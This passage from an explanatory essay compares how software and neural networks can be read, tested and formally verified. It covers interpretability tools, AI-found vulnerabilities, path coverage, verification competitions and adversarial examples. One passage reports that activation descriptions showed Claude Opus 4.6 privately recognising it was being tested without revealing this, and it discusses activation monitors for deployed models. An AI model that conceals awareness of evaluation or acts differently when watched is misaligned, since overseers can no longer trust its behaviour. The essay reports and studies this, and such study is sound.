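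In one example, the researchers asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and the model correctly answered Austin. The graph showed that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". To test the graph, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and switched on features for California. The model then answered Sacramento, as they had predicted from the graph.

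The method gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even the successes covered a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Wherever the substitute failed to reproduce the original model, the graph contained an error term that nobody could interpret. In about half of the Claude-written poems they investigated, the researchers found features for a planned rhyme word that were active before the model began the line. In the others, either the model did not plan the rhyme or the substitute did not capture the features for it. A missing feature therefore does not show that a mechanism is absent, and an engineer would need to know it is absent to rule out a failure.

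Each graph also explains the answer to only one prompt, so the method is more like tracing one run of a program than reading its code. To find a general rule, an engineer has to check whether the same mechanism operates on other prompts.

Some researchers now argue that they can study the original units directly. Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* starts from a well-known unit in an image network that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers explained such units by *superposition*, the idea that a network with more concepts than units packs unrelated concepts into the same unit. Cammarata helped find early evidence for this idea but now thinks researchers misread it. The essay's working hypothesis is that most of the patterns a unit detects are related and develop from one another. For example, one unit that detected the letters "iy" came to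 detect "diy" and then the phrase "do it yourself".

In preliminary checks of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of the units had one main job, counting strong positive and strong negative outputs separately, and that 2–4% were not yet understood. A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 had found only about 1.7% of units interpretable in the model it studied. Cammarata acknowledges that the new figures depend on what counts as one job and on how weak a response the researcher includes.

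In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) measured how well descriptions of individual units in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a language model whose weights anyone can download, predict the units' behaviour. When they removed the weakest 92.2% of the unit outputs each time the model processed text, its average prediction error rose by only 2.9%. AI agents then ran experiments on individual units and wrote a short description of each. Given a description, another model could distinguish passages that activated the unit from random text with 95% accuracy.

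These results show that people and AI agents can learn something predictive from the weights. But random text is an easy comparison, because most of it has nothing to do with the unit's subject. An average error can also hide large errors on rare inputs, where an engineer might most expect a failure. Tigges and colleagues describe a unit that is mainly about Colorado but has a rare second role involving tornadoes. Even a perfect description of when a unit switches on would not show whether the model's final answer is right.

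The results may not apply to every model. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a comment on the research forum LessWrong, testingthewaters (2026) points out that outsiders cannot tell whether the methods work on commercial models with secret designs, although at least some of the methods probably do.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a different method, which translates a model's *activations*, the numbers inside it as it processes an input, into sentences. The researchers trained two copies of a language model together, one to describe the activations in words and the other to reconstruct them from that description alone. Earlier tools also revealed information about activations, but people still had to interpret their complicated results (Anthropic, *Natural Language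 Autoencoders*, 2026).

Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the researchers used the method to look for unsafe behaviour. In some tests, the descriptions indicated that the model had recognised that it was being tested, although this did not appear in its written output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked these cases with other methods. They note that nothing in the training explicitly favours faithful descriptions. A description could contain enough information to reconstruct the numbers and still mislead a human reader.

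Other researchers read out the concepts that a model represents in its middle layers before it answers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version of one tool for this, the Jacobian lens. It recovers the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than the original, though they ask readers to treat the result as preliminary.

This experience led Anthropic's interpretability team to change its aims. According to Lindsey (2026), *Interpretability team priorities update*, the team's main goal used to be to understand fully how networks work by breaking them into readable parts and describing how the parts interact. It now gives priority to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account has proved difficult, but translating activations into text is proving workable, and Anthropic uses such tools in monitors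 for its deployed models. The team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

Lindsey says these tools are increasingly needed because the written reasoning of newer models may reveal less. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Smith and colleagues, explains that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already moved from ambitious reverse engineering to more practical work.

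The change of aims affects how well engineers can foresee failures. A monitor that reads activations can detect a problem while the model is running, and an investigator can use the same tools to find out why the model misbehaved. But engineers can't use either method to list, before release, the inputs on which the model will fail. Full understanding might make such a list possible, but researchers have so far achieved it only for very small networks.

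### Faults in code that anyone could read

Another assumption in the common view is that people find faults in a program because they can read its code. Open-source software is a good test of this, because anyone can read its code and experts have reviewed much of it for years. In 2026, AI models began to find large numbers of security faults, or *vulnerabilities*, in this code.

In February, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found more than 500 previously unknown vulnerabilities. According to Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026), Anthropic gave the model standard tools but no specialised instructions, and people validated each finding. Some of the faults had survived decades of expert review, according to Anthropic's product page *Claude Security*.

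According to Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*, the same model also found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser over two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them high-severity. That is almost a fifth of the number of high-severity Firefox vulnerabilities Mozilla fixed in all of 2025.

The tools that Anthropic supplied in February included debuggers, which let a user stop a running program and examine it, and fuzzers, which feed a program large numbers of unusual inputs. The results therefore show what a model can find by both reading and running code, rather than by reading alone.

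By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities to the maintainers of 281 open-source projects and knew of 97 that had been fixed, according to a copy of its figures on Openwall (2026), a site that hosts a security mailing list. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 projects, and maintainers had fixed 629.

The total number of suspected faults was much larger, at 37,966. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and judged 6,009, or 94.2%, to be real. The 6,009 include faults that someone had already reported and faults that maintainers may decide not to fix. Anthropic also sent 3,225 findings to maintainers without this outside check, so some may be false alarms.

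Anthropic's brief published descriptions show how simple a long-missed fault can be. In NSS, a security library that Firefox uses, the code allowed for 22 optional items in the opening messages of a secure connection, but there were 23. In the office program LibreOffice, code for importing a line from a drawing converted a 32-bit number to a 16-bit one, which resembles the mistake in the Ariane 5 software. An unsigned 16-bit number cannot exceed 65,535, so a count of 65,540 would turn into 4. A program that sets aside memory for 4 items and then writes 65,540 overwrites other data.

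Another example is wolfSSL, a library for encrypted communication, which used a 32-bit number to track a message's length. The count restarted from zero after about 4.3 billion bytes, and an attacker could exploit this to forge the code that shows a long message is genuine. Ordinary tests rarely include messages this long, but someone who notices the 32-bit counter can calculate the length at which the count restarts.

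Each of these faults was *inspectable*, because the code contained everything a reader needed to find it. But code counts as *inspected* for a fault only if someone has read the relevant lines with the right question in mind. In the NSS case, the reader had to count the items and compare the total with the limit, because the number 22 does not look wrong on its own. A reviewer reading the same lines to understand how connections work, or to check a different change, could easily have missed the problem.

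The outside checks also show that other people can find such faults. VulnCheck, a security company, found that maintainers had fixed 18 of the vulnerabilities on Anthropic's public list before Anthropic reported them. Different researchers now sometimes report the same fault. Anthropic says human review is the slowest part of its process.

These counts do not show how many faults the models missed. They also cover a type of fault that is unusually easy to confirm. No program should write outside the memory it has set aside, so a reviewer can recognise the mistake without the program's specification. A reviewer would need the tax rules to check whether a tax program applies a deduction correctly, and would have even less to check a pedestrian detector against.

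The AI models that found these faults are themselves learned models, and Tigges and colleagues used AI agents to describe the units of a network. AI has therefore made both types of component easier to read, but reading a program is more useful for predicting failures. A confirmed fault in a program usually comes with the condition that triggers it, such as a message longer than 4.3 billion bytes. A description of a network's unit identifies the kind of text that tends to activate it, but an engineer still has to find out whether any of that text leads to a wrong answer.

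## Checking every path, by testing or by proof

Engineers can miss faults when they read a component, so they also test it by running it. They cannot try every input, but many inputs make a program do the same thing. The braking program, for example, either brakes or does not. If a program has only a few paths from input to output, a tester can try them all. People who think the difference is one of kind say that neural networks have no such paths.

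### How many paths a program has

Most programs have far too many paths to trace. In their philosophy paper *Software Intensive Science*, Symons and Horner (2014) point out that every two-way branch can double the number of paths. They estimate that programs have about one such branch in every ten lines, so a program of M lines has 2^(M/10) paths. A program of 1,000 lines has 2^100 paths, or about 10^30. By their estimate, checking one path per second would take about ten trillion lifetimes of the universe.

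Symons and Horner conclude that nobody can know how errors are distributed in a program of more than about 300 lines. They estimate that a program of that length has about 100 million paths, but 300 lines give 2^30 paths, or about a billion, and a program reaches 100 million at about 270 lines. The difference hardly matters, since almost all modern scientific programs have more than 50,000 lines.

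Even a computer testing a billion paths per second would take about 40 trillion years to test every path in the 1,000-line program, and Symons and Horner add that someone would have to test the testing program too. They accept that some paths do not matter, such as those an airbag controller would take at more than 300 miles per hour. But if engineers skip those paths, nobody knows what the controller does at those speeds. They argue that engineers must test every path in a pacemaker, and so typical pacemaker software is very simple.

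Angius (2014), in *Computational idealizations in software intensive science*, replied that this limit is not unique to software. A physicist who infers a law from a finite number of observations has not observed every case either. On this view, untested paths are an example of the problem of induction, which also applies to learned models and bridges.

Testing every path can still miss a fault. The braking program with the mistyped 8 has two paths. At 12 metres per second, it correctly brakes for an obstacle 5 metres away and correctly does not brake for one 20 metres away. These two tests cover both paths, but at this speed the program fails at every distance above 9 metres and up to 12.

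### What aircraft rules require

Aviation authorities do not require tests of every path. For software whose failure could cause a crash, DO-178C, the standard they accept for aircraft software, requires a weaker form of testing called *modified condition/decision coverage*, or MC/DC. A *decision* is the yes-or-no question at a branch, and a *condition* is one of the simple questions that make it up. The tests must make each decision come out both ways and show that each condition can change the decision while the other conditions stay the same.

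Suppose a car brakes if the radar or the camera detects an obstacle and the system is switched on. The three conditions have eight combinations, but four tests are enough:

| Test | Radar detects | Camera detects | System on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | no | yes | brake |
| B | no | no | yes | do not brake |
| C | no | yes | yes | brake |
| D | yes | no | no | do not brake |

Tests A and B differ only in the radar, B and C only in the camera, and A and D only in whether the system is on. A decision with n conditions needs at least n + 1 tests, whereas trying every combination takes 2^n.

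MC/DC can leave almost all paths untested. In a program with 100 separate branches in a row, each with a single condition, two runs can satisfy the rule, one with every condition true and the other with every condition false. Suppose an early branch sets `interval` to 0 if a sensor is faulty and to 5 otherwise. A later branch does nothing if the display is off, and otherwise divides by `interval`. The program works with a faulty sensor and the display off, and with a good sensor and the display on, but it divides by zero with a faulty sensor and the display on.

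In practice, aircraft engineers run many more tests because DO-178C requires them to base tests on the requirements. They then measure coverage to find code that those tests never reached.

A neural network can satisfy the same rule with almost no testing. The code that runs a ReLU network repeats the same steps for each unit, and its main decision is whether a total is above zero. A single input that switches one unit on and leaves another off produces both outcomes. An engineer could reach full coverage with that one test and still know very little, because the network's behaviour depends on its weights. The 2017 paper on DeepXplore, a testing tool, proposed measuring the share of units that at least one test switches on. But a few inputs can switch on most units and still leave nearly all combinations of units untested.

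### Paths that no input can take

A network's *activation pattern* is the set of units that are on for a given input, and it corresponds to a path through a program. A network of 100 units has 2^100 patterns in theory, the same as the number of paths in a 1,000-line program. But if the component has only a few inputs, most of these patterns or paths can never occur.

In a network with two inputs, speed and distance, and one layer of 100 ReLU units, each pair of input values is a point on a plane with speed on one axis and distance on the other. The example unit from earlier is on when 0.506 × speed − 0.395 × distance − 0.9995 is above zero, so a straight line separates the points where it is on from those where it is off. The 100 units give 100 lines, and each region between the lines has its own activation pattern.

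With no lines, the map is one region. Each new line crosses each earlier line at most once, so the tenth line has at most nine crossings, which divide it into at most ten stretches. Each stretch cuts one region in two, so the tenth line adds at most ten regions. A hundred lines therefore make at most 1 + (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 5,051 regions. This equals 1 + 100 + 4,950, where 4,950 is the number of pairs of lines.

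Suppose a program without loops runs 100 yes-or-no checks on the same two inputs. Each check tests whether a × speed + b × distance + c is above zero, with its own values of a, b and c, and the program never changes the speed or the distance. The boundaries of these checks are also 100 lines on the map. The code contains 2^100 paths, but inputs can follow at most 5,051 of them.

Symons and Horner's formula therefore overstates the number of paths in such a program. It is right for some programs, such as one that reads 100 independent on-off settings and branches on each, which can take all 2^100 paths. In both programs and networks, the number of possible paths depends on how many inputs there are and how the branches use them.

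An engineer can check the two-input network completely. Within each region the output is a linear function of speed and distance, so its highest and lowest values are at the region's corners. If the allowed speeds and distances form a rectangle, each corner is a crossing of two lines (at most 4,950), a point where a line meets the rectangle's edge (at most 200) or one of the rectangle's four corners. Running the network on these points, at most 5,154 in total, gives its exact highest and lowest outputs over all of the infinitely many allowed inputs. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, used the same method on networks with 32 units and three inputs, which have at most 8,436 corners.

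### Where the comparison breaks down

A program's branches have names and reasons, so a reader who sees `if sensor_fault` can ask whether the program should treat all faulty sensors alike. The reader has no similar question to ask about a learned model's boundary, such as the line where 0.506 × speed − 0.395 × distance equals 0.9995.

A program's output can also jump at a branch, for example from no braking to full braking. A ReLU network's output doesn't jump where its pieces meet, because each unit outputs zero on its line and almost zero just beyond it. A classifier's answer still jumps when it picks the label with the highest score. A program's paths can calculate nonlinear functions, such as the square of the speed, and then checking the corners is not enough.

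The count grows quickly with more inputs and layers. One layer of 100 units with five inputs has at most about 79 million patterns, few enough for a computer to check. The cruise controller in *Closing the Loop* has the same number of units and inputs, but its units are in five layers of 20. Each layer can cut every existing region into at most 21,700 pieces, so there are at most 21,700^5, or about 5 × 10^21, regions. Checking a million of these per second would take about 150 million years. The real number may be much smaller, but nobody can know it without examining the network. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) gives the general rule that the number of regions grows at most like n^(L×d), for L hidden layers of n units and d inputs. The number of paths through a program grows similarly when later branches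 test values that earlier branches calculated.

Programs can have loops and stored data, which simple networks lack. A program that reads a message byte by byte takes a different path for each length, so the number of paths has no fixed limit. The fault in the wolfSSL library appeared only after about 4.3 billion bytes. A program can also behave differently depending on data it stored hours earlier. In a *feed-forward* network, numbers only move from input to output, so the network does the same arithmetic for every input and keeps nothing from one input to the next.

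Systems built around networks bring back loops and memory. A chatbot runs its network once for each piece of a word it produces, then adds that piece to the next input. A cruise controller's command changes the speed and distance it receives a moment later. Large language models also have billions of weights and use operations that are not linear within each pattern, so counting their patterns would help little.

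### Proving something about all paths at once

Testing checks paths one at a time, but a proof can cover them together. Suppose a program starts with a total of zero and has 100 branches, each of which adds either 1 or 2. It has 2^100 paths, but we can prove that the total never exceeds 200 by checking, once per branch, that it adds at most 2.

Symons and Horner discuss one form of proof, *model checking*, in which a tool checks a model of the software against a set of rules. They argue that showing that a program matches a well-understood model generally takes about as long as testing every path. This may be true of an arbitrary program, but engineers can write programs so that short proofs exist.

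Some tools find such proofs automatically by calculating with ranges of values. In 2003 a French tool called Astrée proved that the main flight-control program of the Airbus A340 had no run-time errors, such as dividing by zero or storing a number that is too large for its format. An error of this type caused the Ariane 5 failure. The Airbus program had 132,000 lines of C code, and by Symons and Horner's formula its number of paths would have almost 4,000 digits. The proof did not show that the program's steering commands were right.

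The same method works on a neural network. If the speed is between 10 and 12 metres per second and the distance is between 10 and 12 metres, the example unit's total lies between 5.06 − 4.74 − 0.9995 = −0.68 and 6.072 − 3.95 − 0.9995 = 1.12, so its output is between 0 and 1.12. A tool can pass such ranges from layer to layer up to the final output. If the whole final range is safe, the tool has proved, without counting any patterns, that every input in the starting ranges is safe.

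The ranges can be too wide to prove anything. Suppose two units both output x, where x is between 0 and 1, and the network subtracts one from the other. The answer is always 0, but the ranges alone allow anything from −1 to 1. Better tools avoid this by tracking how each unit depends on the input. If the result is still too wide, they split the problem by dividing the range of inputs or by treating a unit's "on" and "off" cases separately. Each split can double the work, so a hard problem may take far too long.

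### What no general method can decide

Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that no general method can decide what arbitrary programs do. Suppose a method could tell whether any given program ever outputs "brake". To find out whether a program P ever stops, someone could write a new program that runs P, ignores its output, and then outputs "brake". The new program outputs "brake" exactly when P stops, so the method could also decide whether any program stops. Alan Turing had shown in 1936 that no method can do this. Rice's theorem extends this reasoning to every property of what programs calculate, except properties that all programs have or none has.

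Engineers can still prove things about a particular program despite the theorem. The Astrée result is one such proof, and the braking rule is simple enough to prove by hand. The theorem assumes a computer with unlimited memory. With finite memory, a method could in principle check every state, though even one kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 possible states.

A general method can always determine whether any input makes a ReLU network without loops break a linear rule, even in exact arithmetic. The network has a finite number of activation patterns, and for each one a standard calculation shows whether such an input exists. No general method can do this for arbitrary programs. This is a difference in kind, but it favors the networks, contrary to the common view. It comes from their simple form rather than from learning, since the same method works for a program without loops whose branch conditions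 and calculations are all linear.

Learned models of other designs can lack this advantage. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) examines the problem of deciding whether any input makes a transformer encoder, a type of network used for language, give a chosen answer. No method can always decide this for the idealised encoders that theorists usually study. When the encoder uses numbers of fixed width, as on a real computer, the question is decidable but can still be extremely hard.

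### How hard it is to check a network

A decidable problem can still take a long time to solve. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues introduced Reluplex, an early tool for verifying ReLU networks, and proved that verifying these networks is *NP-complete*. A proposed counterexample is quick to check, but finding out whether one exists is as hard as thousands of other problems for which nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. One of these is 3-SAT, which asks whether all the clauses in a list can be true at once, where each clause is three statements joined by "or", such as "A or B or not C".

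Soltanalian gives a way to turn any such list into a network. Each clause gets four ReLU units, and a statement has the value 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. Three of the units contribute 1/3 for each true statement, and the fourth subtracts any amount by which their total exceeds 1/3. A clause therefore contributes 1/3 if at least one of its statements is true and 0 if none are. The network's output can reach a third of the number of clauses only if all the clauses can be true together. Values between 0 and 1 do not help. A tool that could quickly find the highest output of any ReLU network could therefore solve any 3-SAT problem quickly.

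Such networks might be hard to check only because their weights fit together so exactly. Soltanalian tested this idea by adding small random errors to every weight and bias, and proved that even then, under a standard assumption in computer science, no tool can check all such networks quickly on average. The proof concerns the worst networks that someone could design, so it does not show that trained networks are usually hard to check.

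Tools that always give an answer search through cases, and in the worst case the number of cases grows exponentially. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) describes this as unavoidable. NP-completeness alone does not prove that, because whether NP-complete problems can be solved quickly is still an open question, known as P versus NP.

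Until October 2026, many researchers relied on a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables, n. OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted it that month. According to Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, the new algorithms take time 2^(n × log log n / √log n), up to a constant factor in the exponent. The fraction log log n / √log n shrinks very slowly as n grows. With base-2 logarithms, it is about 0.66 when n is 2^100 and 0.13 when n is 2^10,000.

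The refutation removes one reason for thinking that exponential time is necessary. Froese and colleagues had used the hypothesis to argue that going through all of a network's regions is essentially the best possible method, but their proof that the problem is NP-hard does not depend on it. Brunner and colleagues recommend an older, weaker hypothesis from 1990, which remains plausible. It implies that 3-SAT cannot be solved in time 2^(n^c) for any c below 1. Many conclusions based on the refuted hypothesis still hold under the weaker one, with slightly smaller exponents.

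The new algorithms do not help anyone verify a real network. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, calculated the problem size at which Anthropic's algorithm would overtake the best older methods. Even with Majdoddin's improvements, and for lists with as many clauses as variables, that size is about 2^420 clauses, far more than the roughly 2^266 atoms in the observable universe.

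### Verified programs and the faults they still had

Engineers have proved some important programs correct. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues published a proof for seL4, an operating-system kernel, the core program that controls a computer's memory and other resources. The kernel has about 8,700 lines of C, so Symons and Horner's formula gives it about 10^262 paths. The proof shows that the C code does only what its specification allows, and a computer program checked every step. Testing had already found 16 faults in the kernel, and work on the proof uncovered another 144. The proof is about 200,000 lines long and took about 20 person-years. It assumed that the hardware, some low-level code and the compiler were correct, although later work removed the need to trust the compiler.

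A *compiler* translates a program into instructions for a processor. Xavier Leroy and colleagues built CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that its translations keep the program's meaning. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah reported testing C compilers with randomly generated programs. They found more than 325 previously unknown faults and made every compiler they tested produce wrong code. In CompCert, the faults were in parts that the proof did not cover. One came from a description of the processor that omitted the limit on a 16-bit number. They found no wrong translations by the verified part in about six years of computing time.

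Proofs about systems spread over several computers show a similar pattern. In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues found 16 faults in three such systems whose developers had proved them correct. Some of the faults crashed servers or gave users wrong results. Most were at the interface between verified code and unverified code, such as the operating system. Others were in the specifications and in the tools that checked the proofs.

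These cases show that a proof can rule out failures that testing would miss. They also show that engineers should look for the remaining failures in the assumptions, the specification and the code outside the proof.

An annual competition evaluates tools that automatically verify ordinary programs. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (2026) reports on its fifteenth edition, in which some tools supplied evidence for their answers and other tools checked that evidence.

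### What tools have proved about networks

Tools that verify neural networks have had their own competition since 2020. Each tool gets a network, a property and a time limit, and must prove the property or find an input that breaks it. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) ranks seven tools on 25 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) covers 13 tools, 30 sets and 553 networks with between 100 and 138 million parameters.

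The properties vary widely, as these examples from Ladner and colleagues show:

| Network's job | Parameters | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Advising aircraft how to turn to avoid collisions | 13,000 | Ten rules about the advice for given ranges of position and speed |
| Classifying photographs | 138 million | Small changes to one or more pixels do not change the label |
| Recognising indoor objects | 466,000 to 7.4 million | Moving the camera by about a hundredth of a millimetre does not change the label |
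| Recognising certain kinds of question to a chatbot | 4,000 | Reworded versions of a sentence get the same label |
| Generating a picture of a car at a chosen distance and estimating that distance | 500,000 to 68 million | The estimate stays close to the chosen distance |

The best tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems (94%) in the main part of the 2026 competition, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to the other 1,182. Some of the aircraft problems took days when researchers first tried to solve them, and the 2026 tools had about two minutes for each. Researchers chose the problems partly to suit the tools, so the 94% is not a success rate for networks in general. Some of the teams that proposed problems left out problems that a simple method could already prove, and some made their networks smaller or simpler than usual. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed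 several of the problem sets, did both.

The tools that check networks are programs too, and they have faults. Eight of the 13 gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The tool Agate did so 955 times, partly because of a fault in the code that wrote out its counterexamples. Many tools also reason about exact numbers, while the computer that runs the network rounds them, so an input very close to the limit can count as safe or unsafe depending on how the computer does the calculation. The organisers hope eventually to require tools to supply proofs that another program can check.

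### Proof needs something to prove

A proof can cover only what people have stated, and many tasks have no full specification. For the aircraft networks, people could state which advice is wrong in a given situation. For photographs, people usually try to prove that small changes to the image do not alter the label. Such a proof does not show that the label is correct, and neither does the rule about shifting an image by one pixel.

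To check an image classifier, researchers start from pictures that people have already labelled. One network in the 2026 competition labels 83.54% of a set of 10,000 small test images correctly. For 66.04% of the images, the verifier α,β-CROWN also proved that the label stays correct when every colour value changes by up to 2 steps on a scale of 255. A network of the same design, trained for changes of up to 8 steps, labels 57.19% correctly, and the proved share is 35.49%. Both networks could still mislabel any picture outside these ranges, and nobody has listed the pictures that a camera might take.

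The competition's car pictures show a way to widen the property. One network generates a picture of a car from a chosen distance and four other numbers that vary the scene. Another network estimates the distance from the picture. When the two are joined, the tool can check the estimate for every picture in a range, because the chosen distance is the right answer. The proof applies only to pictures the generator can produce, which may not include everything on a real road.

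A hand-written pedestrian detector would have the same problem. Engineers could prove that the ARGO car's program never divides by zero or writes outside its memory, but they couldn't prove that it finds every pedestrian.

### Programs that AI writes with proofs

Writing proofs has taken a lot of work, and AI can reduce it. A developer writes a specification, and an AI model writes a program together with a proof that the program meets it. A *proof checker* such as Lean then checks the proof. The checker is a small program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules, so nobody has to understand or trust the model's reasoning. Anthropic used Lean in the same way to check its refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

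The specification for the braking rule is that the program brakes exactly when v²/12 is at least d. If the model writes 16 instead of 12, no valid proof exists and the checker rejects the program. But if the specification assumes a dry road, the checker accepts a program that will hit an obstacle in the rain. A weak specification can allow even worse programs. A program that never brakes satisfies the rule "do not brake when the obstacle is further away than the stopping distance", and an AI model could write a valid proof that it does. People still have to read the specification closely, though it is usually much shorter than the program and its proof.

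Some AI-written software comes without a proof. Two people built Vibecheck, which finished second in the 2026 network competition, over two months with Anthropic's Claude Code. It settled 3,108 problems and was one of the five tools with no recorded wrong answers. That is good evidence from testing, but it does not prove that Vibecheck will be right about the next network it checks.

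## Inferring untested inputs from tested ones

When engineers have no proof that covers every input, they have to judge the untested inputs by the ones they have tried. If the braking program responds correctly to an obstacle 5 metres away at 12 metres per second, it seems safe to assume that it will also do so at 5.01 metres. Engineers routinely reason this way about bridges and amplifiers. Whether they can do the same for a program or a neural network depends on how sharply its output can change between nearby inputs.

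### Why software can jump

In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985), David Parnas argued that we cannot infer a program's behaviour on untested inputs from its behaviour on tested ones. Parnas, a software engineer, wrote the paper's eight short essays to explain why he had just resigned from a panel that advised the US government on computing for missile defence. One essay compares software with older kinds of engineering.

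Continuous functions describe an analog system such as an old radio, so a small turn of the volume knob causes a small change in loudness. Parnas wrote that such a system can contain "no hidden surprises" as long as its parts stay within their normal operating range. Engineers can therefore test a few points, check that the parts stay within that range, and use the mathematics to infer how the system behaves between those points.

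Digital systems move between separate states rather than varying continuously. Early ones had so few states that engineers could test them all. Computer hardware has far more, but it consists mostly of repeated small circuits, and engineers can test one copy of each exhaustively. Software has a huge number of states and little repetition, and continuous functions do not describe it. Parnas called this "a fundamental difference that will not disappear with improved technology". He thought that mathematical logic might one day do for software what continuous mathematics does for bridges, but that it could not yet handle even small systems. Logic has since been used to verify substantial software, such as the seL4 kernel.

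The braking program jumps from no braking to full braking. A tester who knows only that it does not brake at 12 metres per second for an obstacle 12.001 metres away cannot infer what it would do at the same speed for one 12 metres away.

### How steeply the output can change

If Parnas was right, neural networks should be easier to test than programs, because the output of a ReLU network is a continuous function of its inputs. Yet people who believe that networks fail unpredictably often give continuity as a reason, since there are always untested inputs between any two tested ones.

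Both arguments leave out how steep the function is. Continuity guarantees only that the output will change very little if the input changes by a small enough amount, and "small enough" might mean a millionth of a metre. A more useful guarantee is a number L such that, for any two inputs x and y,

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L · |x − y|

Here f is the network and |x − y| is the largest difference between x and y in any single input. The smallest L that works is the Lipschitz constant. The example unit from earlier multiplies speed by 0.506 and distance by −0.395, so its L is 0.506 + 0.395 = 0.901. If neither input changes by more than 0.1, its output cannot change by more than 0.0901. No L works for the braking program, because two distances can be arbitrarily close and still fall on opposite sides of the jump.

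Suppose a learned controller takes speed and distance as inputs and must never command an acceleration above 2 m/s². Suppose also that its command changes by at most L times the largest change in either input, and that in every test the command is 1.5 or less. If L is 1, the command cannot reach 2 until an input has changed by 0.5, so each test covers a square of inputs one unit wide. An engineer then needs 40 × 100 = 4,000 tests to prove that the controller stays within the limit at all speeds up to 40 metres per second and all distances up to 100 metres. If L is 1,000, each square is a thousandth of a unit wide and the engineer needs 4 billion tests.

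The number of inputs matters even more. For a system with five inputs, such as the cruise controller in *Closing the Loop*, raising L from 1 to 1,000 multiplies the number of tests by 10^15. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 separate values, and testing just two settings of each, in every combination, would require a number of tests more than 45,000 digits long.

Engineers can calculate an upper bound on L for any ReLU network. If the absolute values of the weights going into each unit add up to at most 3, each layer can at most triple a change in its input, so five layers can multiply it by at most 3^5 = 243. The true L is often much smaller, because the units that would amplify a change are rarely all on at once, but finding it exactly is as hard as the verification problems described earlier. Engineers can also keep L small by limiting the weights during training. Continuity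 therefore lets them use tested inputs to bound a network's outputs on nearby untested ones, which they can't do for programs with jumps, but this is practical only when L is small and there are few input variables.

### Adversarial examples

In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that changing a picture too slightly for people to notice could make an image classifier mislabel it. The altered pictures often fooled other networks, even ones trained on different data. Researchers call such inputs *adversarial examples*.

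In a 2015 paper, Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Szegedy argued that simple addition was enough to explain why tiny changes to an image can fool a network. Some researchers had suspected that the cause was the complicated, curved shape of the functions that networks calculate. Suppose one unit computes a weighted sum of all 150,528 values of a photograph, each between 0 and 1. The smallest change that an ordinary image file can record is one colour step, or 1/255. An attacker raises every value with a positive weight by one step and lowers every value with a negative weight by one step. Each change moves the sum only slightly, but all of them move it in the same direction. Together they shift it by 150,528/255, or about 590, times the average size of a weight.

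Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out. If the weights are all about equally large and each value goes up or down by one step at random, the total typically shifts by only √150,528/255, or about 1.5 times the size of a weight. Suppose the unit gives the right answer unless its total falls by 100 times the size of a weight. An attacker can cause a failure by changing about 25,500 of the values, roughly one in six, by one step each. A tester who adds random noise would need a shift about 66 times the typical one, which in practice never happens.

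Goodfellow and colleagues used a similar method on a full network. They took the calculation that adjusts the weights during training, applied it to the inputs to find which direction of change in each one would increase the error, and moved every input slightly in that direction. In their best-known example, a network that had been 57.7% confident that a picture showed a panda became 99.3% confident that it showed a gibbon.

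Training on altered pictures makes networks harder to fool but hasn't solved the problem. In 2024 Brian Bartoldson and colleagues trained a classifier that resisted a standard set of attacks on 74% of a well-known collection of small pictures, when the attacks could change each value in a picture by up to 8 steps. The best classifiers label nearly all of the unaltered pictures correctly. The researchers estimated that people would label only about 90% of the altered ones correctly, because some no longer showed what the originals did. Proofs that a classifier resists every allowed change give lower figures than tests with attacks, such as 35.49% in the 2026 verification competition for changes of the same size.

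This sensitivity comes from adding up very many inputs, so a hand-written program that adds up thousands of weighted pixel values and compares the total with a limit can fail in the same way. Training makes the sensitivity more common, because engineers use it for tasks with very many inputs and the usual training procedure does nothing to keep L small.

How much adversarial examples matter also depends on who chooses the inputs. If nobody is trying to cause a failure, changes in lighting and sensor noise are unlikely to line up with the weights, so a correct answer on one picture is good evidence about slightly noisier versions of it. It is poor evidence if an attacker can alter the picture.

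### Inputs made of words

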